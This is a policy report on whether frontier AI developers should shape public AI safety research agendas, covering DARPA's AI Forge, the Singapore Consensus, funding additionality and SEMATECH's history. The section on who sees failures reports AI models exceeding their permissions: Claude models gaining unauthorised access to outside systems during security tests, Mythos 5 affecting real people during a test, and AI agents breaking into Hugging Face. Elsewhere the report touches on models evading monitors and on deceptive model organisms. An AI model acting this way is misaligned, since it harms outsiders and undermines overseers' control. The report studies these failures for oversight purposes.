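# Should frontier AI developers help write the public research agenda for AI safety?

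## What a public agenda for AI safety research is, and how developers already take part

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Alignment research is the part concerned with what a system tries to do. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute describes the aim as AI that operates "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, monitor models in use, or work out how society can cope when prevention fails.

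Much AI safety research happens inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments now fund some of it too. A public research agenda is the published list of problems that a public funder says it will pay researchers to work on, in order of priority. Frontier developers already help write these agendas, even though the research is about their own products. Officials who draw up an agenda have to decide whether developers should take part, and on what terms.

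### From one line in a plan to a grant

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included a sentence calling for DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, to lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The sentence did not specify any problems within these three fields. Interpretability research tries to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. Control covers ways to keep a system within bounds and correct it, and adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

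The problems came out of a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the founding report of the resulting programme, eight frontier AI companies met there with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on a set of research challenges. DARPA published fifteen of these in June, five for each field.

DARPA's report lists five challenges under "interpretability". One is to find the root cause when an AI system fails after a long series of steps and the investigator cannot see inside the model. Another is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research beyond the level of human experts. The science challenge is worthwhile, but few readers of the Action Plan would have guessed that "interpretability" included it. Somebody at or around the workshop added it, but an outsider cannot tell who, because DARPA does not name the eight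 companies in the report or attribute any challenge to a particular company or agency.

DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute, and nearly 130 answered. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the firm that runs the programme's website, describes the remaining steps. Riverside Research, the contractor handling applications, sends out a call for proposals. Each university may submit one abstract, addressing one challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners, who get twelve months and, in the first cycle, up to $1.5 million. At the end, they demonstrate their results to the council. In August 2026 GovSignals still listed no active projects, so no team had yet completed the process.

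Funding research involves two decisions. Agenda-setting means choosing the problems and how much of the money each gets, while grant selection means choosing which applicants get grants. Suppose a team has an excellent idea for measuring how chatbots affect people in a mental health crisis. AI Forge has no challenge that covers it, so even the best reviewers could not help. That is understandable, since DARPA built the programme for national security, but it means that agenda-setting had ruled the idea out in January, before anyone had written an application. Keeping company staff away from the judging of applications is a sensible precaution, but it would not change which problems are eligible for funding.

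In AI Forge, companies may help make both decisions. The National Science Foundation says in *NSF and DARPA release new report and RFI* that a forum of universities, industry and government will "fund, guide and manage" the projects. GovSignals does not list the Governing Council's members.

### Five degrees of influence

A developer can take part in setting the agenda by submitting written comments, giving expert advice, co-funding, co-writing the agenda or holding a veto. These are listed roughly from least to most influential, but a company that pays a third of a budget may well have more influence than one author among a hundred.

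A written comment only puts an idea in front of the people drafting the agenda. The clearest American example is from 2025, when officials set out to rewrite the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which states federal priorities for three to five years of AI research. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) gave the public from 29 April to 29 May to comment and allowed each institution one response of at most ten pages. It asked in particular about research that industry is unlikely to do. The government later posted 333 responses. Officials also promised to consider earlier comments on the AI Action Plan, which numbered over 10,000 according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

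Companies used the opening to ask for different things, Washington Technology reported in *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025). Anthropic asked for public funding for mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a model's inner workings. Google wanted investment in algorithms, chip design and manufacturing. IBM recommended research on smaller, open-source models built for specific tasks and urged the government to leave third-party audits out of its AI standards. IBM's letter therefore combined a research priority with a position on regulation, and officials had to separate the two.

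It is hard to tell whether these comments had any effect. Anthropic asked for interpretability research in May, the White House included it in the Action Plan in July, and Anthropic praised the choice in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that doesn't sell AI models, was urging federal agencies to fund interpretability at about the same time, so the sequence is weak evidence that Anthropic's request made the difference. The request for comments also lets the government reuse submissions without attribution, so even a successful comment may not be identifiable in the plan. There may also be no finished plan to compare the comments with. In August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House science office "still owes" an AI plan, which may well be this one.

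Expert advisers, unlike commenters, can discuss the agenda with the funder. They can say that a problem is already solved, hopeless or badly framed, and respond if the funder disagrees, though the funder still decides. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that the British government launched in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A similar arrangement is taking shape in the United States. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice inviting universities to describe their research, DARPA warned that it would share their answers with outside advisers, including representatives of frontier companies once those companies join the forum. The stated purposes include "program development", so company staff could learn what well over a hundred universities are able to do and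 advise on what the programme should ask of them.

A developer that co-funds research can change the size of the budget and, if it attaches conditions, which problems get funded. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, for example, both belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project. AI Forge may become a 2026 example. DARPA promises university teams access to frontier-scale models and computing power, but it is unclear how much of that the companies will donate.

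Joint authors can propose research problems, rewrite them and object to other people's. The best-documented case of joint authorship is the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities that grew out of a meeting the Singapore government convened in April 2025. Bengio and 87 co-authors set out the first version in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part.

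Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in their individual capacities. Most of the fourteen steering committee members are academics, and one is from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. None of the three lead writers works for a developer. They started from existing reviews of the field, sent a draft to the committee and everyone at the meeting, and revised it over several rounds until it contained what they call points of broad consensus.

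The result includes proposals that could burden developers. The contributors call for secure access so that independent third parties can test models, and for ways to inform outside authorities when developers use powerful systems internally. The first proposal is in tension with what IBM had asked Washington for a year earlier. But the organisers also devoted a companion report to managing the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), partly because agents had become "a major industry focus" and because doubts about their reliability were slowing adoption. Agents are a real source of danger, so the choice is easy to defend, but developers also had good reason to welcome it.

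No funder has promised to pay for the research on the Singapore list, though its writers hope to inform potential funders. Strictly speaking, then, the list is a contribution to a public research agenda rather than an agenda itself. AI Forge is tied much more closely to funding. Universities may apply to work only on the fifteen challenges that companies and agencies agreed on, and DARPA plans to revise these every six months, which could give the companies regular chances to help rewrite them. For anyone worried about developers' influence, those fifteen paragraphs probably deserve more attention than Singapore's much longer document.

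As of 2026, no public AI safety agenda is known to have given a developer a veto, meaning the power to keep a problem off the list whatever everyone else thinks. Informal vetoes are harder to rule out. If a group includes only what all its members accept, any member can block an item by declining to agree, and nobody outside the group will learn that the item existed. DARPA reports that its workshop reached consensus, but it does not report whether participants disagreed about any problems or what happened to those problems if they did.

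### Why let them in, and why not

The argument for including developers in writing the agenda is that they know things outsiders do not. They work with their models before release and see which safety methods fail in use. Some of the most pressing questions arise inside the companies, where academics have no access. For example, the contributors to the 2026 Singapore list report that frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. A civil servant working from published papers could easily miss this problem, or describe a version of it that was out of date by the time grants were awarded. Developers can also contribute equipment. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, argues that some research needs both the companies' massive scale and the universities' depth, and is "difficult to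 pursue in either environment alone".

However, developers have a stake in which problems the agenda favours. Some problems are commercially convenient, meaning that studying them helps a developer improve its products, cut its costs or argue its case on regulation, however much or little it helps safety. A problem can be both convenient and important, as interpretability probably is. The worry is narrowing, a shift of the agenda towards convenient problems that goes further than the evidence on risk supports. This can happen without bad faith if people recommend the work they understand and find useful. On its programme page, *AI Forge*, DARPA openly offers companies national security credibility, access to top university talent, and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. Developers know a great deal about how to build this infrastructure,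 which is the set of tools other people will use to check whether the developers' own systems behave as they should.

### What older consortia can and cannot settle

The AI cases are too recent to show which of these arguments is right. AI Forge had funded nothing by late summer 2026, and the Singapore list has no budget. Older industries have a longer record with research consortia, which are bodies through which competing firms plan or carry out research together, often with public money. Consortia usually stick to pre-competitive research, whose results rivals are willing to share because it does not decide which of them wins customers. DARPA also calls the problems in AI Forge pre-competitive. American chip makers founded SEMATECH in the 1980s with federal support, and the European Technology Platforms were industry-led groups that wrote research priorities for public funders to draw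 on. Both ran long enough for outsiders to examine what the companies asked for and what the public got.

The comparison is weakest on who is harmed by a bad agenda. Chip makers and the government that helped to pay both wanted better ways to make chips, and chip makers that chose the wrong problems could expect to lose sales. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who never bought it, and good safety research may show that a company should hold back a model it has spent billions of dollars on. The chip makers' record is therefore a decent guide to whether rival AI developers will share what they know, but a poorer guide to whether they will propose research that could keep their own products off the market.

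## Finding the safety research that developers will not pay for themselves

Public money buys little if it goes to research that a developer would have paid for anyway. The people writing an agenda therefore need to know which topics developers will fund without help. They can make a first guess from economic theory and roughly check it against surveys of the companies' published work.

### Why a firm leaves useful research undone

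Richard Nelson made the classic case in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm that discovers something general keeps only part of the benefit, because other firms can use the result free. Suppose a way of detecting lies in a model's answers would cost £2 million to develop and be worth £10 million to the world, but only £1 million to the company that developed it. The company would sensibly decline to develop it. Nelson's argument applies most strongly to basic research, whose results arrive late and are often useful in markets where the firm does no business. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that knowledge is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge it until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

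The results of some safety research may also count against the developer's own product. A study might find, for example, that heavy users of a chatbot become dependent on it. The developer could then expect lawsuits, new rules and pressure to redesign the product so that people use it less. The study might be worth £10 million to the public but lose the company £50 million. A patent can ease Nelson's problem by letting the discoverer charge for the result, but it doesn't help here because the company's loss doesn't come from copying. A government could subsidise the developer to do the study, but the subsidy would have to cover that loss as well as the cost of the research, so paying somebody else is much cheaper.

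*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that economic incentives may keep AI companies from studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a similar argument about legal risk. It discusses "model organisms", simple models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem safely. A company's lawyers may not welcome this work, because the company is easier to sue for negligence if it can be shown to have known that its products might be dangerous.

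Developers also have an incentive to look for faults, because they would much rather hear about one from their own staff than from a newspaper. The theory is therefore better at predicting that developers will keep awkward findings private than that they will never look for them.

### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, read titles and abstracts, and put each of the 80 papers they found into a single category. Four topics took 69 of the 80:

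| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Seven other topics together | 11 | 14% |

The top category fits the theory well. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots far more helpful, which makes them easier to sell. Interpretability fits less well because its commercial benefits are indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, so the count may reflect one company's history and values more than the incentives of companies in general.

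The review then assessed what each topic does for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. On that basis, it identified three topics that companies had barely studied and probably would not take up. Companies had produced one paper on model organisms, none on multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact) and two on safety by design. Safety by design covers attempts to build AI on different and more provably safe foundations, and includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are.

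This picture dates from mid-2024, and parts of it are out of date. In *Real-World Gaps*, Strauss and colleagues studied a wider set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 such papers from companies (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 from universities (6% of theirs).

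A gap between 4% and 6% is weak evidence against the companies, but the breakdown by topic is more revealing. About 1.6% of the companies' papers are on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, twice the universities' 0.8%. Only 0.5% are on misinformation, a third of the universities' 1.5%. Wrong answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly hurts other people, so this is the pattern one would expect if commercial interest were steering the work. The counts are small, though, with only eight corporate papers on misinformation, and they depend on keyword searches.

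Commercial interest cannot explain every gap. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven families of American and Chinese models, and the papers at leading AI conferences, for research on two harms of heavy AI use, addiction and the loss of skills that people stop practising. In 2025 they found ten articles on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000. Only two of the papers they found dealt with addiction, and none with lost skills. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid research that might lead customers to use their products less, but universities don't have that reason and neglected the subject too. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry's lead, and also that these harms are slow, hard to measure and hard to publish on quickly. They admit that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception. If those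 practical difficulties are part of the reason, taking company staff off an agenda committee won't be enough to get the topic studied.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the newest and largest count. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It covers everyone who publishes there, so it shows what the whole field neglects, not just what companies neglect. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. The totals imply about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the group's share fell because the rest of the field grew nearly fortyfold.

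All these counts depend on what "safety" means. Silva reserves the word for research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts discrimination and privacy under ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard include hate speech and false information, and arrive at roughly 12% of conference papers in 2025, about twice Silva's share. Companies also use the word broadly. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of 424 OpenAI web articles and 180 publications, found that OpenAI's public writing groups many different concerns under AI safety. An official comparing two maps should check whether they define safety the same way before concluding that anything has changed.

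### What the maps miss

Developers do a lot of research that they never publish. This is the most serious objection to counting papers, and Delaney and colleagues raise it themselves. A developer may withhold a safety result because it also makes models more capable and would help competitors, or because it would show attackers which defences to get around. Staff may also not want to spend a month writing it up.

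Secrecy may also be growing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis of company blogs and paper lists, reports that safety researchers at DeepMind told its author that permission to publish is getting harder to obtain. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the drop in publications. The analysis also found that safety's share of posts rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, though the fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams started blogging more.

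The objection matters a great deal for some topics and hardly at all for others. Robustness research is valuable to companies and risky to publish, so they probably do well over ten papers' worth, which strengthens the case for leaving much of it to them. But nobody has suggested a strong commercial reason to keep research on safety by design secret. Unpublished research is most likely on topics that companies already want to fund, so on the whole the maps probably understate how lopsided company research is.

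The review's count of zero for multi-agent safety is misleading even about published work. DeepMind had a team working on games and multi-agent systems and had released a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the review's search rules missed them.

Research that a developer keeps private also benefits the public less than published research does. If a developer discovers how its model learned to deceive testers and tells nobody, the discovery may protect that developer's customers but not a rival's. A government that pays for the same research and publishes it duplicates the work, but the money is not entirely wasted.

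Budgets would be better evidence than papers, but outsiders rarely see them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to customers and an assumed 5% to safety. Public promises are a poor substitute for budgets, too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but by May 2024 it had disbanded the team responsible.

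### Who else pays

Governments pay for some of the research that companies neglect, so a topic that gets little attention at the companies may still be well covered elsewhere. Besides the Alignment Project and AI Forge, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims at mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Delaney and colleagues point out that this part of safety by design will get plenty of attention even if companies ignore it.

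Philanthropy is the other large source of funding. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the biggest funders, published a list of 21 technical research directions it wanted to support, including theoretical approaches to alignment. Grants also fund outside scrutiny of developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

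However, a growing part of this money depends on the success of the companies that the research is meant to examine. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Berger's figure is a projection for all charitable causes, so it is a poor guide to how much would reach safety research.

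Anthropic has since gone public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a fall in the share price before then would reduce what they can give. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion in October. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares. It says its safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving, so outside safety researchers cannot count on money from it.

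Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people close to the field about the chance of an 80% fall in AI companies' values or revenues within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher, though this is not a careful forecast. After such a fall, the OpenAI foundation's stake would be worth $26 billion and the Anthropic founders' pledge about $22 billion. Chen also suspects that established safety donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth in AI. There is therefore good evidence that the new money depends on share prices, but weaker evidence that existing funding does.

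One of Chen's respondents wondered whether a crash would matter, since safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. That is partly right, but over a billion people already use these systems, and a crash would not switch them off. Developers would probably cut their own research just as donors ran short. Tax revenue would also fall if AI weakened the wider economy, but a government can commit money for several years and borrow to keep its promise. This is a decent argument for publicly funding long projects that a philanthropist might have to abandon halfway.

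### Ranking topics by what a public pound adds

Economists call the research that happens only because of public money its additionality. The opposite is crowding out, where public money replaces what a company would have spent anyway. A simple score combines these with the importance of the topic. Let *v* be the safety value of one extra pound of research on a topic, on any consistent scale. Let *d* be the amount by which companies cut their own spending on the topic for each public pound. The public pound then adds 1 − *d* pounds of research, and its value is:

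*v* × (1 − *d*)

The values below are invented to show how the score works.

| Topic | *v* | *d* | Research added by £1 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to misuse | 10 | 0.8 | £0.2 million | 2.0 |
| Alignment theory | 5 | 0.1 | £0.9 million | 4.5 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4 | −0.3 | £1.3 million | 5.2 |

Robustness to misuse would rank first on importance alone, but it comes last here because developers would do most of the work themselves. Each £1 million of public money adds only £200,000 of research. Alignment theory is half as valuable per pound, but companies would spend so little on it that nearly all the public money adds new research.

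In the last row *d* is negative, because public research draws in private money. This may have happened with research on control in the strict sense, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, and the only paper they knew of that used this framing came from researchers at Redwood. Delaney and colleagues predicted that developers would take up the idea if outsiders showed it was promising. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed a Google DeepMind paper on whether models can evade monitors that read their written reasoning. DeepMind might have done this work without Redwood's example, so this is only weak evidence that *d* can fall below zero.

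The ranking is fairly insensitive to errors in *v*. With *d* at 0.8, robustness would need a *v* of 22.5 to match alignment theory, more than double the value in the table. But if *d* for robustness were 0.5, its score would be 5.0 and it would overtake alignment theory. When *d* is high, small errors in it change the score a lot, and moving from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it.

The simple score also leaves out what companies do with the money they save. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can use for research, model development or customers. If public grants take over some of a developer's robustness work, the developer could use the freed resources for other safety research or to make its next model more powerful. Call the safety value of a released pound *w*, and the score becomes *v* × (1 − *d*) + *d* × *w*. If the company moves the money to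 other safety work worth 3 per pound, the scores are almost level: robustness rises to 4.4 and alignment theory to 4.8, while control falls to 4.3 because developers took the extra money for it from something else useful. If the released money does slight harm, with *w* at −1, the robustness score drops to 1.2. A public funder could reasonably ask a developer where the savings will go before paying for anything with a high *d*.

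Philanthropists may also cut their funding in response to public spending. If they withdraw 40p for each public pound spent on alignment theory, on top of the companies' 10p, the topic's score falls from 4.5 to 2.5. A funder should therefore find out what Coefficient Giving and its peers plan to support, as well as what developers plan to support.

### Estimating *v* and *d*

Nobody can measure *v* directly, so the practical method is to ask a range of experts how they would divide an extra £10 million among the topics, have them write down their reasons, and look at how widely they disagree. Comparing the answers of experts with and without ties to developers would show whether commercial interest or inside knowledge affects how they divide the money.

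The experts need to judge the value of spending another pound on a topic, rather than the value of the topic as a whole. Britain's £59 million for provably safe AI probably lowers the value of one more pound there. Talent can also run out before money does. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found. Where such projects are scarce, *v* may be high for the first few grants and drop quickly afterwards.

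Neglect also does not prove that a topic is worth funding. Agent foundations has a very low *d*, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of its main proponents, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Someone who still gives alignment theory a *v* of 5 should be able to explain why the institute was wrong or which other kind of theory they have in mind.

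For *d*, the maps and the incentive analysis give a starting point. Developers could improve on it by telling a funder in confidence what they spend on each topic and what they plan to spend. But a company that wants free research has reason to understate its plans, and one that wants to keep outsiders away from a subject has reason to overstate them. Asking for past spending as well makes misreporting harder, because the funder can compare last year's plans with what the company spent.

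A funder could also choose ten suitable topics, fund five of them, chosen at random, a year before the others, and see whether developers' hiring, spending and publications fell in the early group. With only a few frontier developers, the result would be noisy, and one company's change of strategy could hide any effect of the funding. Even a clear fall could be ambiguous. SEMATECH's members cut their own research after the consortium began, and such a cut can mean either that the public is paying for work the companies would have paid for or that rivals have stopped duplicating each other's work.

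The evidence supports sorting *d* into about three levels: low, medium and high. A topic's rank should be trusted only if it holds when its *d* is moved by one level. Topics also need to be fairly narrow, because a topic with a high average *d* can include work with a low one. "Safety evaluations" as a whole looks like a poor use of public money, because developers already run many tests to satisfy customers and regulators. Independent testing could still have a low *d*. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to design tests that are easy to pass, and a company's own test is a bad replacement for an independent one.

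The estimates will also go out of date. In about a year, control research went from having no papers from companies to being mentioned in the White House's AI Action Plan. DARPA's six-monthly revisions would be a good time to check again what developers have started paying for.

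## Collecting what developers know, and the record of SEMATECH

A list of neglected topics doesn't tell a funder what is going wrong inside the companies. The main argument for giving developers a part in the agenda is that they can supply this knowledge, and it depends on four claims:

1. Developers see important failures before anyone else does.
2. Outsiders could not find those failures on their own.
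3. Developers will report them truthfully.
4. The reports will change the agenda's priorities for the better.

The argument depends on all four. If developers saw failures first but kept quiet about the worst ones, an agenda based on their reports would give too much weight to the problems they are comfortable discussing. If they reported everything and no priority changed, asking them would have achieved little.

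### Who sees the failures

Developers can examine far more of their models' behaviour than outsiders can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic checked for further cases with a search that nobody outside the company could have run. It searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. It found no others as serious.

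But a company can have a record of a failure without knowing it. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026. It found that incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If an official had asked Anthropic's staff in June about their worst failures, they could have answered honestly and still left this one out.

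Outsiders sometimes find a failure before developers do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. But the institute was testing the model with its cyber safeguards off, which most academics can't do. Outsiders probably need developers to tell them about failures like this unless they have access themselves, in which case they can find some on their own. A funder could therefore learn part of what developers know by asking for access instead of advice.

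Public documents can also mislead a careful reader. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, but withheld some material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

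An official working from the public version would probably have given monitoring research too little weight. This is good evidence for the knowledge argument, because private information changed the minds of people who already knew the subject well. It doesn't show how much public money monitoring should get, since Anthropic may now fix the weaknesses at its own expense, in which case public money would add little. The review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a single document written by the company they were assessing. They could easily have missed anything its staff had overlooked or left out.

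### Why rival chip makers kept their methods to themselves

It is harder to judge from a few months of AI cases whether companies will report truthfully to a shared programme. SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium, has a much longer record.

American firms were losing the chip market to Japan in the mid-1980s because their factories were less productive. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American plants got 80–90% of their wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98% through. The Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment.

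Several companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987, and by 1988 it had 14 members, including IBM, Intel, AT&T and Texas Instruments. Congress had already relaxed antitrust law for research consortia, and agreed to match the members' contributions with $100 million a year of defence money. Moore puts total federal funding at about $850 million.

The government paid half of SEMATECH's costs but had little control over its research. Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme so that industry would lead it, according to *Federal Research* (1992), an assessment by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. DARPA, the agency that now runs AI Forge, oversaw the government's money and attended board meetings but had no vote.

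The members first planned to develop better manufacturing processes together. They would spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, mostly on building and running a shared factory. IBM and AT&T each offered a memory-chip technology for it. The plan went badly, and accounts differ on why. Moore says that some members expected to receive next-generation technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing, that the consortium lacked a full-time leader, and that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) says the main reason was that members were reluctant to share process technologies on which their success in the market depended.

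These explanations are compatible, but the one about secrecy matters most here. SEMATECH's members had nearly ideal conditions for candour, with a common foreign threat, a legal exemption and matching public funds. They still withheld the knowledge that would have made the first plan work.

Members told GAO that one of SEMATECH's most important contributions was giving them a place to discuss manufacturing problems, and many discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. They were more willing to describe a problem than to share a solution that gave them a competitive advantage. Writing an agenda mostly requires descriptions of problems, so the SEMATECH record is more encouraging for agenda-setting than for joint research.

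Some of the sharing depended on anonymity. In what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking, members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each received the full set with only its own figures identified. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that one company found it was paying more for electricity than any other member and used the figures to get a lower rate. Other members learned they were falling behind.

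SEMATECH also borrowed engineers from its members, usually for about two years. In 1992 these engineers made up around 60% of its technical staff. They brought their companies' best practices, and some brought pet projects that had little to do with the consortium's strategy. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to steer contracts. Developers' staff who advise on a safety agenda could well bring both inside knowledge and pet projects too.

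### The survey that changed the programme

In 1989 SEMATECH changed direction after an internal study of what its members planned to buy. GAO reports that they intended to get less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the survival of the American equipment industry. SEMATECH moved money from joint process development to contracts with suppliers. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, above the 20% minimum that DARPA had earlier had to insist on.

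This is probably the best example in SEMATECH's history of private knowledge improving a research agenda, since no outsider could have added up the members' purchasing plans. But the executives from the member companies and the suppliers who wrote the 1987 programme had missed the problem. Each company presumably knew its own plans, and the danger became clear only when somebody collected them all. Involving the right companies was therefore not enough, and GAO concluded that a proper assessment of the suppliers at the start would have directed money to the important projects sooner.

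Working with suppliers was easier for the members because they could all use a better machine without revealing their own methods. But the suppliers worried about their own secrets. As Ham and colleagues describe, SEMATECH responded by holding most equipment projects at the suppliers' sites and generally letting them own the resulting intellectual property. At first, the members also had exclusive rights to buy the new equipment for a year. In 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive it first, because suppliers needed to sell worldwide.

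The new direction had drawbacks. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, but GCA closed anyway. SEMATECH also dropped research on testing, assembling and packaging chips. DARPA had reason to voice some concern about the move away from longer-term research. About 80% of SEMATECH's research money supported projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. When DARPA proposed in 1992 to move its funding to projects of its own choosing, SEMATECH officials objected that these would take ten years to become useful.

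MCC, a consortium founded in 1982 to do long-term research, ran into the same tension. Its members wanted quicker commercial returns, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Companies seem good at identifying the problems that will hurt them in the next few years, but less willing to pay for research on later ones. In line with Nelson's argument, Moore himself said government had an indispensable role in supporting long-term basic research.

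### How the chip industry's roadmap worked

SEMATECH's members and their suppliers went on to plan research across the whole industry through a roadmap, a dated list of technical targets and the obstacles to each. For each coming generation of chip manufacturing technology, the companies worked out which new materials and machines they would need and when. They then looked for "showstoppers", the unsolved problems that could delay the whole schedule, and directed more research to those.

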